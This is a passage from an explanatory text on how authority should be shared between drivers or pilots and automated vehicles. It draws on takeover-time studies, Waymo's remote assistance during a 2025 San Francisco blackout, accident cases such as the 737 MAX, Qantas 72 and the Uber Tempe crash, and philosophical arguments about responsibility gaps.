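The rule doesn't settle who should prevail when both parties are able, and its inventors made an exception to it. In an emergency, their prototype could take over the driving by itself, but the driver could take it back, even though the car had acted because she was too slow. They let her do so to comply with the law of the time, but a better reason is that the car may have misjudged her.

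### Who may start each step, and who may veto it

For a car that does all the driving under some conditions, one arrangement that respects the rule would look like this:

| Step | Who may start it | Who may veto it | What the other party must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | The driver | The car, outside the conditions it can handle | Whether the system is now driving |
| Monitoring the driver | The car | The driver, by not using the system | What the car has detected and what it will do about it |
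| Transition demand | The car | Nobody, though the driver may fail to respond | Why she must drive and how long she has |
| Takeover | The driver, asked or unasked | The car, briefly | That she is really driving and has not just touched the wheel |
| Refusal or delay of a takeover | The car | The driver, with a firm and sustained input | The reason and the likely wait |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | The car, or the driver on request | The driver, by taking over | That the car is stopping, which traffic behind also needs to know |
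| Handing back | The driver | The car, until she shows she is ready | Which functions are still on |

Activation is the simplest step. In HAVEit, only the driver could normally change how much of the driving the car did, although the car could suggest a change. If the car's sensors deteriorated, the display showed that the most automated mode was unavailable. The driver also needs to know whether her request succeeded, because she may press the button and look away before the car has taken over.

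Once the car is driving, it has to track whether the driver could take over. Sensors in the wheel and pedals can detect her hands and feet, and a camera can follow her eyes, though poor light or sunglasses may prevent this. Bellet, Cunneen and colleagues (2019), in *From semi to fully autonomous vehicles*, point out that insurers could use the same data to set her premium. She therefore has a reason to ask what the car records, as well as how it assesses her alertness.

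When HAVEit's monitoring detected that the driver was drowsy or distracted, the car could start handing the driving back to her, even though she had just become less able to drive. The engineers' reason was that she was still responsible, and the drivers who tried it accepted it well. The handover makes sense if the alert rouses her while the car can still drive, but not if she is already asleep.

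### How long drivers need

A transition demand is the system's request for a person to take over driving within a limited time, which researchers call the time budget. The budget usually runs out when the car reaches something it cannot handle, such as a blocked lane or missing road markings.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. They measured the time from the demand, or from the event that made a takeover necessary, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. Across 520 experimental conditions the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within the same study show what made the difference:

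| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something hands-free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the demand* | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Demand with sound instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

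*Five or fewer studies.

The longest average takeover time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers who have time use it to look around and adjust their seat, so a slow takeover isn't necessarily a bad one. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age on takeover time, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and respond promptly even when they don't have to.

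The average takeover time is a poor measure of safety, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. Suppose takeover times average 3.4 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds, about what one experiment found for older drivers in dense traffic. Suppose also that they follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. If drivers had seven seconds to take over, about 2% would not have touched the controls in that time.

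Seven seconds is a common budget in experiments. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that it may be too short for many drivers. The experiments they compared recommended anything from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues would rather have the car predict how long this driver will need in this traffic and add a buffer:

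$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

In the experiments compared, the average takeover took 2.65 seconds, and the recommended time budgets left another 6 seconds after it. So most of a good budget comes after the driver has started to act, when she still has to work out what to do. A budget can also be too long. If the takeover request comes well before the driver can see a reason for it, she may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

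### How well drivers drive after taking over

*Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that resembles the lane change. Drivers read a text on a side screen for about six minutes while their simulated car drove itself at 110 km/h behind another vehicle. The vehicle ahead then pulled out to reveal a stationary car in their lane, and the system gave them eight seconds to take over. Two vehicles were approaching in the next lane at 120 km/h. Both were visible in the mirror when the system told drivers to take over, but three seconds later the nearer one was in the blind spot.

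Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 (44%) crashed, most of them into the nearer of the two fast vehicles. Among the 63 who did not crash, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and changed lane after both vehicles had passed, and 22 changed lane between them. The researchers chose the scenario because about half of drivers had failed it in an earlier study, so the 44% crash rate does not estimate how often people would crash on real roads.

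The drivers had enough time to stop. At 110 km/h a car covers about 244 metres in eight seconds. A driver who reacts after 2.72 seconds travels 83 metres first, and firm braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 93, which leaves almost 70 metres to spare. But many of them did not understand the traffic around them. A driver who takes the average time to react and then checks the mirror will be looking just as the nearer vehicle disappears from it. Drivers who avoided a crash could also place more of the surrounding vehicles correctly on a diagram afterwards. A car that had told them about the vehicles behind, or had gone on resisting a move into the occupied lane after they took over, might have prevented many of the crashes.

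Quick reactions can therefore be misleading. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) cites several studies in which fast responses came with poorer steering or speed control. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times with harsher acceleration, more weaving and moderately more crashes. Hurrying may not cause the crashes, because drivers hurry most in situations that are already dangerous. The two large reviews also disagree about what makes people hurry. Zhang and colleagues found faster takeovers in urgent situations and slower ones in traffic, while the later review found the opposite on both points.

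*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a simulator study, found that drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster, especially in their reflexes, but awareness was not the main influence on how well they then drove.

Sleep makes the problem worse. Long automated drives tend to make people sleepy, and Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, tested what happens if they nod off. They let 24 people nap in a simulator while the car drove, after about four hours of sleep the night before. The car then raised their seats and gave them 30 seconds to take over. The participants needed 16.4 seconds on average, though that figure may include drives in which they were already awake. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 500 metres in that time, which is probably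 beyond the range of its sensors.

Here too, speed and quality followed different patterns. In the group's earlier analysis of the same experiment, takeover times rose most after the lightest stage of sleep, but drivers made more errors after deeper sleep. In the first half-minute after they woke from deeper sleep and took over, their heart rates were about ten beats a minute higher than those of people who had been awake, while their brain activity still showed signs of sleep. Tomzig and colleagues recommend not waking drivers from deeper sleep at all, or giving them time to recover before they drive. The simulated road was straight and empty during the takeover, so taking over on a real motorway would presumably be harder.

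### Refusing, stopping and handing back

If a driver grabs the wheel just after waking up, it might be better for the car to keep driving. Bellet and colleagues considered a car that judges its driver unfit and refuses to let her drive, although in 2019 they knew of no prototype that did so. SAE's definitions allow a car to delay handing over control only at Level 4 and above. A refusal protects the driver if she is confused. But if the car wrongly judges her unfit because sunglasses hide her eyes from the camera, and she has seen a danger the car missed, it is keeping control from the only one who knows about that danger. Requiring a firm, sustained push would at least distinguish a deliberate takeover from an accidental one.

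Bellet and colleagues also noticed that the car has more power to refuse than the driver does. If the car asks her to take over and she doesn't feel able to, she is liable for the accident that follows. If she is tired and asks the car to drive, it can refuse, and she is liable again.

Some of this inequality is justified, because a car that agreed to drive in conditions it couldn't handle would be worse than one that refused. But a tired driver needs a third option, and the car could offer her a minimal risk manoeuvre. This is usually a controlled stop, which a system makes when it cannot continue and nobody takes over. Many cars could help her reach the hard shoulder even if they couldn't drive her home.

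HAVEit's prototype made such a stop when the driver ignored repeated alarms, and stayed there until she took over. The risk is minimal only compared with the alternatives, because a stationary car in a live motorway lane is the kind of obstacle that half the drivers in Schnebelen's study failed to avoid safely. The manoeuvre should therefore get the car out of the lane if it can. The car also has to alert the driver that it is stopping, because someone who wakes up partway through may grab the wheel and make things worse.

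When the car hands back the driving, it must stay in control until the driver has taken over. HAVEit's engineers used what they called interlocked transitions, in which the car withdraws only after a clear sign that she has done so. They accepted either a button press or hands on the wheel combined with some force on the wheel or a pedal. These signs prevent a control deficit, but they show only that the driver is touching the controls, and most of the drivers who crashed in the later experiment would have given one of them.

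Banks, Shaw and Large report in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop* that drivers can need 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again. A car could hand back control of steering and speed at once, as Level 3 requires, but keep lane protection and emergency braking on for the next minute. It would have to alert the driver that they were on, or she might mistake the first correction for a fault.

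### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the person in reserve tends to perform badly. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, which is usually the hardest part of the job and which they now do only occasionally. Skills fade when people don't use them, so operators face the worst situations with less practice than they had before the machine arrived. They also have to supervise a machine that the company installed because it did the job better than they did. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

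Plant operators at least receive training, but most drivers pass a test once, and some won't hear their car's transition demand until they have to take over.

The takeover experiments fit her argument quite well. Drivers were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. In Schnebelen and colleagues' best statistical model, people who drove more kilometres a year were more likely to avoid a crash, and automation reduces how much people drive. The model was right only about 71% of the time, and people who drive a lot may differ in other ways, so this is suggestive at most. The model also linked crashes with a stronger ability to ignore distractions, possibly because those drivers had concentrated harder on their reading.

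Practice may not be a complete remedy. Schnebelen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which hands-on training made people take over faster but did not improve where they looked. A car could prompt its owner to drive a few easy miles every week, which would maintain her steering skills but do little to prepare her for a blocked lane with two vehicles coming up behind.

Banks and colleagues conclude that the driver must stay in the loop at all times. This is hard to reconcile with their own evidence that people become complacent and are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. They also say that automation will bring its full benefits only when the driver has no part in driving. If so, the better response to Bainbridge may be a car that can always bring itself to a safe stop, so that the driver's help is useful but not required.

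### Robotaxis: when the car asks for advice

Robotaxis reverse the loop, in that the passenger has no driving duties and the car sends queries to staff in a remote centre when its software is uncertain. Companies differ in how much these staff can do. At Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, "fleet response" agents answer questions from the car's software, according to a Reuters report republished by LexisNexis. The agents give advice, but the car still makes the driving decisions.

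This arrangement fits the consistency rule well. An agent watching over a mobile connection can often tell whether a road is closed but can't reliably brake for a child, so she has authority over the first kind of decision but not the second. Delay also matters less for advice than for remote steering. But if the car asks permission to proceed and waits for the answer, it is only at Level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and it won't proceed when the agent is too busy to reply.

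A power cut in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025 affected up to 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. The company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but that they sometimes request a "confirmation check" before going. The outage caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog, and the slow replies added to the congestion. The crossings are good evidence that the cars could often cope by themselves, but a few cars that stop in the wrong places can block a street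 for everyone.

In a hypothetical company, ten agents who each need 30 seconds per question can answer 1,200 questions an hour. At 800 questions an hour, hardly any car waits. If a blackout triples that to 2,400, the queue grows by 1,200 an hour. After fifteen minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will stand still for fifteen minutes. A company can run with few agents when its cars need help at different times, but that staff is too small for a blackout because all the cars need help at once.

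Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so clearing a street could require moving particular cars first. That may be difficult for remote staff who handle each car as a separate case.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. That seems only partly right, because the software determined when the cars requested human input. Waymo appears to have addressed both operations and software. During the outage it told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that it later began updating the whole fleet to give the cars more context about regional power cuts, which should reduce the number of requests.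 Koopman was more worried about earthquakes, and argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could handle one.

### Signs of a bad loop

Mode confusion, in which a person is wrong about what the machine is doing, is the most dangerous sign because it can leave nobody driving. It often starts when people misunderstand what a function is for. Bellet and colleagues cite a study in which many people misunderstood a "guardian angel" function that steps in just before a collision. Engineers can test for mode confusion by stopping a simulator at random moments and asking the driver who is steering and who is watching the road behind. If many drivers answer incorrectly, another dashboard icon will probably not be enough to fix the problem.

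A count of repeated overrides doesn't show whether the driver or the car is at fault. A driver who pushes through the car's resistance every morning at the same junction may be reckless, or the car may be misreading the road markings there. To tell which, the engineer needs to know what happened after each override. If the driver overrides the car forty times and never comes close to another vehicle, the threshold at which the car resists is probably wrong for her. Having no overrides isn't always reassuring either, since the driver may have stopped checking what the car does.

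Nuisance interventions are warnings, corrections or demands that the situation didn't call for. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) warn that too many signals can hide the important ones. Their example is a marathon runner in hospital whose naturally slow heartbeat keeps setting off an alarm. The alarm measures the heartbeat correctly, but its threshold suits other patients. A car that intervenes in every brisk but safe lane change has the same problem. Jalaeian and colleagues suggest giving critical signals a unique sound or pattern and using different senses, so that one signal doesn't mask another. However, people have to learn new signals first. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, which studies scent as an early notice of a takeover, points out that drivers may understand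 the smell only after they have learned what follows it.

A takeover demand can also come too late. In the most urgent situations that Zhang and colleagues examined, drivers took 2.25 seconds on average to make their first input. If a car issues the demand two seconds before it reaches an obstacle, the average driver will touch the controls after the crash. A slightly faster driver will take over just before impact, and the car's log will record that she was in control, although she could not have avoided the crash. Investigators therefore need to know when the car issued the demand as well as when the driver took over.

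## What happened when vehicles could, or could not, overrule people

Accident investigators have had detailed logs of this kind for aircraft that overruled their pilots and for a test car that did not brake because its developers had limited when it could brake. The table compares those cases with two functions that have saved lives.

| Case | What the machine could do | What it sensed | What the person could do | Outcome | What changed afterwards |
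|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Push the nose down repeatedly | Angle of the wing to the air, from one sensor | Trim against it, or switch off the trim motor | 346 deaths in two crashes | Two sensors, one limited push per event |
| Qantas flight 72, 2008 | Pitch the aircraft down | The same angle, from three units, one of them faulty | Nothing for about two seconds | At least 119 people injured | Better filtering of false data |
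| F-16 ground-collision system, since 2014 | Pull the aircraft up | Flight path and terrain | Override it | 13 pilots saved | Extended to the F-35 |
| Automatic emergency braking in cars | Brake hard | Vehicles and people ahead | Usually steer or accelerate | About half as many rear-end crashes | Newer models prevent more |
| Uber test car, 2018 | Brake hard only after a delay, and only if that would prevent the crash | A pedestrian, wrongly classified | Take over at any time | One death | Delay removed, second braking system left on |

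### The Boeing 737 MAX

Shneiderman gives MCAS, a function on the 737 MAX, as an example of excessive automation. The plane had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When a sensor indicated a high angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. This made the control column heavier to pull, as regulations require. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, and it should never have activated in normal flight.

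The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain could raise it with an electric trim switch, but this also reset MCAS, which could push the nose down again five seconds later. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts nose-down trim, but Boeing had designed the aircraft so that this didn't work while MCAS was operating.

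The captain kept the aircraft under control in this way for several minutes. He then handed over to the first officer, who did not trim enough to cancel each push. The force on the column eventually reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that regulations allow, and the aircraft still descended. All 189 people on board died. Another 157 died on 10 March 2019, when false sensor data led to a similar accident on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

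The pilots did have an override, a pair of switches that cut off the electric trim. The previous day, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault, used the switches and landed safely, but only after 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations. Neither crew knew that MCAS existed, and its intermittent pushes didn't look like the continuous runaway trim that pilots learn to stop with those switches. A stall warning was also shaking the captain's column, and other alerts indicated that speed and altitude readings disagreed.

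Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. It rated a false activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", so the rules did not require it to study in detail how a single failure might cause a false activation. The simulator tests covered a stabiliser movement of 0.6 degrees but not the 2.5 degrees that Boeing later allowed at low speed. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected pushes were enough to reach the limit. Boeing's pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected the crew to correct each push. In terms of the HAVEit engineers' rule, Boeing had given MCAS four times the authority without improving its ability to detect its own errors.

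According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including reliance on a single sensor. In *Case Study Lion Air 610*, Albright (2019) warns other pilots that the argument over blame may obscure the need for better training. The first crew landed the same aircraft safely, which gives him some support. But that crew's captain had discussed the recent sensor replacement with an engineer, which helped him identify the problem. Airlines also could not train pilots to handle a function that Boeing had left out of the manual.

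The FAA, the American aviation regulator, grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order on 18 November 2020 (FAA, 2020). Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required new software that compares both sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and alerts the pilots. MCAS may now activate only once each time the sensors detect a high angle, and it can never move the stabiliser so far that a pilot could not control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone. Pilots must also train in a full flight simulator.

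Some commenters on the proposal, including families of those who died on the Ethiopian flight, objected to the basic design of MCAS and to its shutting off after a failure. The FAA answered that a function must survive a single failure only if the aircraft cannot fly and land safely without it, and that the 737 MAX can do so without MCAS. By the same reasoning, a car whose rear sensors disagree can stop resisting lane changes, because the driver can still drive. A robotaxi, however, needs enough working sensors to reach a safe stop.

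### Qantas flight 72

Comparing sensors does not always prevent this kind of failure. An Airbus A330 flying from Singapore towards Perth on 7 October 2008 had three units measuring its speed, angle of attack and other flight data. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the accident to a fault in one unit and a gap in the software that checked it.

The flight computers normally averaged the angles from the first two units. If either angle differed greatly from the other two values, the computers discarded the new readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This removed almost every false reading, but it failed if a unit sent several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The first unit did this at 37,000 feet, and the computers pitched the nose down by up to 8.4 degrees.

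The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It dropped 690 feet in 23 seconds before he could return it to its cruising height, and it pitched down again, less severely, within three minutes of the first time. The first drop threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew landed at Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport, while alarms they couldn't silence kept distracting them.

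This was the only known case of the software fault affecting a flight in more than 28 million hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. The ATSB noted that the design therefore stayed within the acceptable probability for a "hazardous" failure. The faulty unit had behaved the same way on the same aircraft in 2006, without causing a pitch-down. Airbus rewrote the software that processes the readings, and the manufacturer of the units made them better at detecting bad data.

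The false commands on the Qantas flight lasted less than two seconds each, and the captain then regained control without having to work out their cause. The Lion Air pilots had to keep opposing MCAS unless they could find the right switches. Both machines acted on false data, but the shorter intervention gave the pilot a much better chance to recover.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in hard turns, become disoriented, or concentrate too long on a target. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes and estimates that an automatic system can prevent 98% of them. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths.

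The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, gives two of the design rules. The system must manoeuvre automatically to prevent ground collisions, and it should activate only when necessary. Its developers put another rule ahead of both, that it must do no harm.

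The second of Air Combat Command's rules matters because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. If the system pulled up whenever the ground was close, pilots would switch it off. It therefore waits until almost the last moment when it could still recover the aircraft. By then, a conscious pilot who had seen the ground would normally have pulled up. Waiting this long avoids most of the cases in which the system would overrule a pilot who might be right. The pilot can also override the system, as Defence Blog reports, but it works without any action from the pilot.

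The Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system saved two pilots within four months, and that two others died in F-16s that hit the ground or sea in the last two months of that year. According to Edwards Air Force Base, which tested the system, a student pilot later lost consciousness and the aircraft flew the recovery. An officer at the base said the system could also have saved two people who died in 2001 in a jet without it.

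Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves, involving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, but does not date the total. The research laboratory's total of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft is probably older. The system remains in use. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician working on its components in March 2026.

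A save is fairly easy to identify, because the aircraft was seconds from the ground and the pilot was not pulling up. The save totals show that the system can save lives, but they leave out needless activations and crashes it failed to prevent, so they can't be used to calculate its error rate.

### Automatic emergency braking

Cars provide far more data. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, compared the crash records of cars with and without collision warnings and automatic braking. Cars with only the warning had 27% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead than cars with neither, and cars that could also brake by themselves had 50% fewer. Inagaki and Sheridan's formulas predict the same ranking.

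The benefit seems to be growing. PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government, reported in 2025 that automatic braking cut these crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. It estimated a reduction of only 9% in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. The Insurance Institute also found that pedestrian braking made no difference on unlit roads at night, where drivers need the most help. In darkness, as in fog, the driver and the car are likely to make errors at the same time.

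False activations are harder to count. In February 2022, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of braking for no apparent reason, roughly one complaint for every 6,000 cars. The true number of false activations was probably much higher, since few people report a single unexplained jolt to a regulator. Calculating a useful rate would also require the number of miles driven and a way to check whether the road was clear.

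The crash figures include some of the harm from false activations. If needless braking often caused cars to hit the vehicle ahead, the measured benefit would be smaller. But the figures leave out most crashes in which a following driver hits the braking car, as well as frights that don't lead to a crash. The evidence strongly favours giving cars this authority, though it doesn't show exactly how many needless stops occur for each crash prevented.

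### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 70 km/h killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, used Uber's own automated driving system, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to supervise it. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data.

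| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown object that is not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her |
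| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead, steering round her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds, and the system starts to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But each time the system changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its developers had also not allowed for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

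After the system recognised the emergency, two further design decisions kept it from braking hard. Uber had added the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert her. After the delay, the system could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision, not merely to make an unavoidable one less severe.

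Uber also limited how sharply the car could brake. Deceleration could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, up to a maximum of 7 metres per second squared. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, under these limits, removing the delay would have reduced the impact speed only from about 63 km/h to 56. If Uber had also let deceleration increase by up to 20 metres per second squared each second, the limit it adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h.

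The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between commands if both systems sent them. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done somewhat worse, but the results are still good evidence that the Volvo's own emergency braking could have saved her.

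Uber relied on the operator instead. She could take control at any time by steering, braking or accelerating, and the company told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel. But her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. Uber had stopped putting a second person in its test cars a few months before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also called her distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, and found that Uber had not done enough to counter that complacency.

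Jalaeian and colleagues advise designers to use the least assertive technology that will work and to have it defer to people. Uber's design was about as unassertive as an emergency braking system can be, but it had no attentive person to defer to. Deference protects people only if the machine has good evidence that the person can act.

Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber removed the delay and let the system brake hard to reduce the force of an impact. The system also kept an object's movement history when it reclassified the object. Volvo's braking system now stayed on, and a rule set which system had priority. Each car had two operators, and a camera checked that the one in the driver's seat was watching the road. Uber reported no increase in false hard braking without the delay, although its cars were now driving no faster than 40 km/h.

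### What separates the good cases from the bad

The cases suggest four features that a machine with authority over a person should have. The first two reduce how often it acts wrongly, and the other two limit the harm when it does.

Independent sensing means that a single fault shouldn't be enough to make the machine act. A single fault could trigger the original MCAS. The A330 had three units, but its software could still act on false data from one of them. More sensors therefore help only if the software can identify the faulty one. It also helps if the machine can detect something the person cannot, as with the F-16's terrain map, which still works when the pilot is unconscious.

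A narrow trigger keeps a machine from overruling people in most disagreements. MCAS was designed to have a narrow trigger, but a false reading made the aircraft appear to meet its conditions for most of the flight. The F-16 system's trigger is more useful because it leaves the pilot free to act until almost the last moment. In Tempe, Uber made the trigger too narrow by excluding collisions that the car could make less severe but not avoid.

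The case for brief intervention comes mainly from comparing the two airliners, and the best evidence for an override that people know about comes from the two Lion Air crews. They flew the same aircraft on consecutive days with the same false reading, and the crew that used the cut-out switches survived. This is about as close to a controlled experiment as accidents provide, though the captains differed, as did the information they had. A driver who knows she can overcome the resistance in her steering wheel with a firm push is in a better position than either crew.

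However, these cases can't establish that the four features caused the different outcomes. People know about Lion Air 610 and Qantas 72 because the machines were wrong, and they count F-16 saves because the machine was right. Comparing one machine's failures with another's successes would make almost any difference between them look important. The A330's flight computers may have prevented accidents that nobody recorded during those 28 million hours, and the F-16 system may have pulled up needlessly on flights nobody publicised.

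The people were also in different situations. Most of the pilots and drivers these systems saved were failing to act (Inagaki and Sheridan's case alpha), while the Lion Air and Qantas pilots were flying properly and resisting the machine. None of the five cases is a good example of case beta, in which the machine correctly stops an unsafe action. The evidence for letting a car brake for an inattentive driver is therefore much stronger than the evidence for letting it block a driver's lane change.

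The four features are still reasonable requirements, because each has a clear mechanism and the engineers who repaired these systems adopted several of them. But only emergency braking has enough data to measure the benefit of giving a machine authority, and even there the count of mistakes is incomplete.

### What robotaxi crash data can add

In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the crashes of the company's robotaxis over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The robotaxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for the company, and a fair comparison is difficult because human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported. But differences this large would be hard to explain by reporting alone, especially for serious injuries, which people usually report.

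Deaths are too rare to compare fatality rates reliably over that mileage. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average human driving over the same distance would cause fewer than one. A fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below that average. The average also includes motorways and country roads, where robotaxis have done little of their driving. Crash rates also leave out other kinds of failure. The cars that blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut may not have hit anyone, but they could have delayed an ambulance.

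A bigger limitation for the lane change is that a robotaxi has no driver to overrule. Its record shows how a machine driving alone compares with people driving alone, but the choice between a driver and her car depends on who is right when they disagree. Suppose a driver makes the wrong choice about changing lanes once in 1,000 attempts and a car does so once in 5,000. If their mistakes were independent, the car would be right in about five of every six disagreements. But disagreements may be most common when one of them has information that the other lacks. If drivers mostly objected because they had seen something like the fallen ladder, the car could be wrong in most disagreements and still have a much better safety record.

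## Assigning responsibility for the machine's decisions

A car that can overrule its driver will sometimes be wrong, however good its record. Suppose a driver steers to avoid a ladder in the road, but the car holds its lane and hits the ladder, and she breaks her arm. She might blame the manufacturer, but its engineers may have tested the function carefully, and they could not have known about that ladder. Some philosophers think nobody is to blame in cases like this, although somebody should be, and they call this a responsibility gap.

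### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the ordinary rule that a machine's operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The manual matters because it lets the operator predict what the machine will do, and so control it.

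No manual can describe in advance what a machine will do if it keeps learning while it works. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in a tall building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The system learns by trial and error, so it is bound to make some mistakes, and its maker could not have predicted this one.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could neither predict nor control what it chose to do, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for the actions of children who have left home. The commanding officer sent the aircraft into battle but didn't choose its target. The aircraft did, but Sparrow thinks that something can be held responsible only if it can be punished,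 and that it can be punished only if it can suffer.

The argument can be put in a form that also covers cars:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. When an autonomous machine causes harm, its makers and users may have lacked that control or foresight.
3. The machine itself cannot be to blame.
4. For some of these harms, somebody ought to be to blame.
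5. Therefore, there are harms for which somebody ought to be to blame but nobody is.

Matthias and Sparrow draw opposite practical conclusions. Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines, so morality and the law will have to adapt. Sparrow thinks it would be unethical to use autonomous weapons, because an army that kills people without anyone being answerable treats them like vermin.

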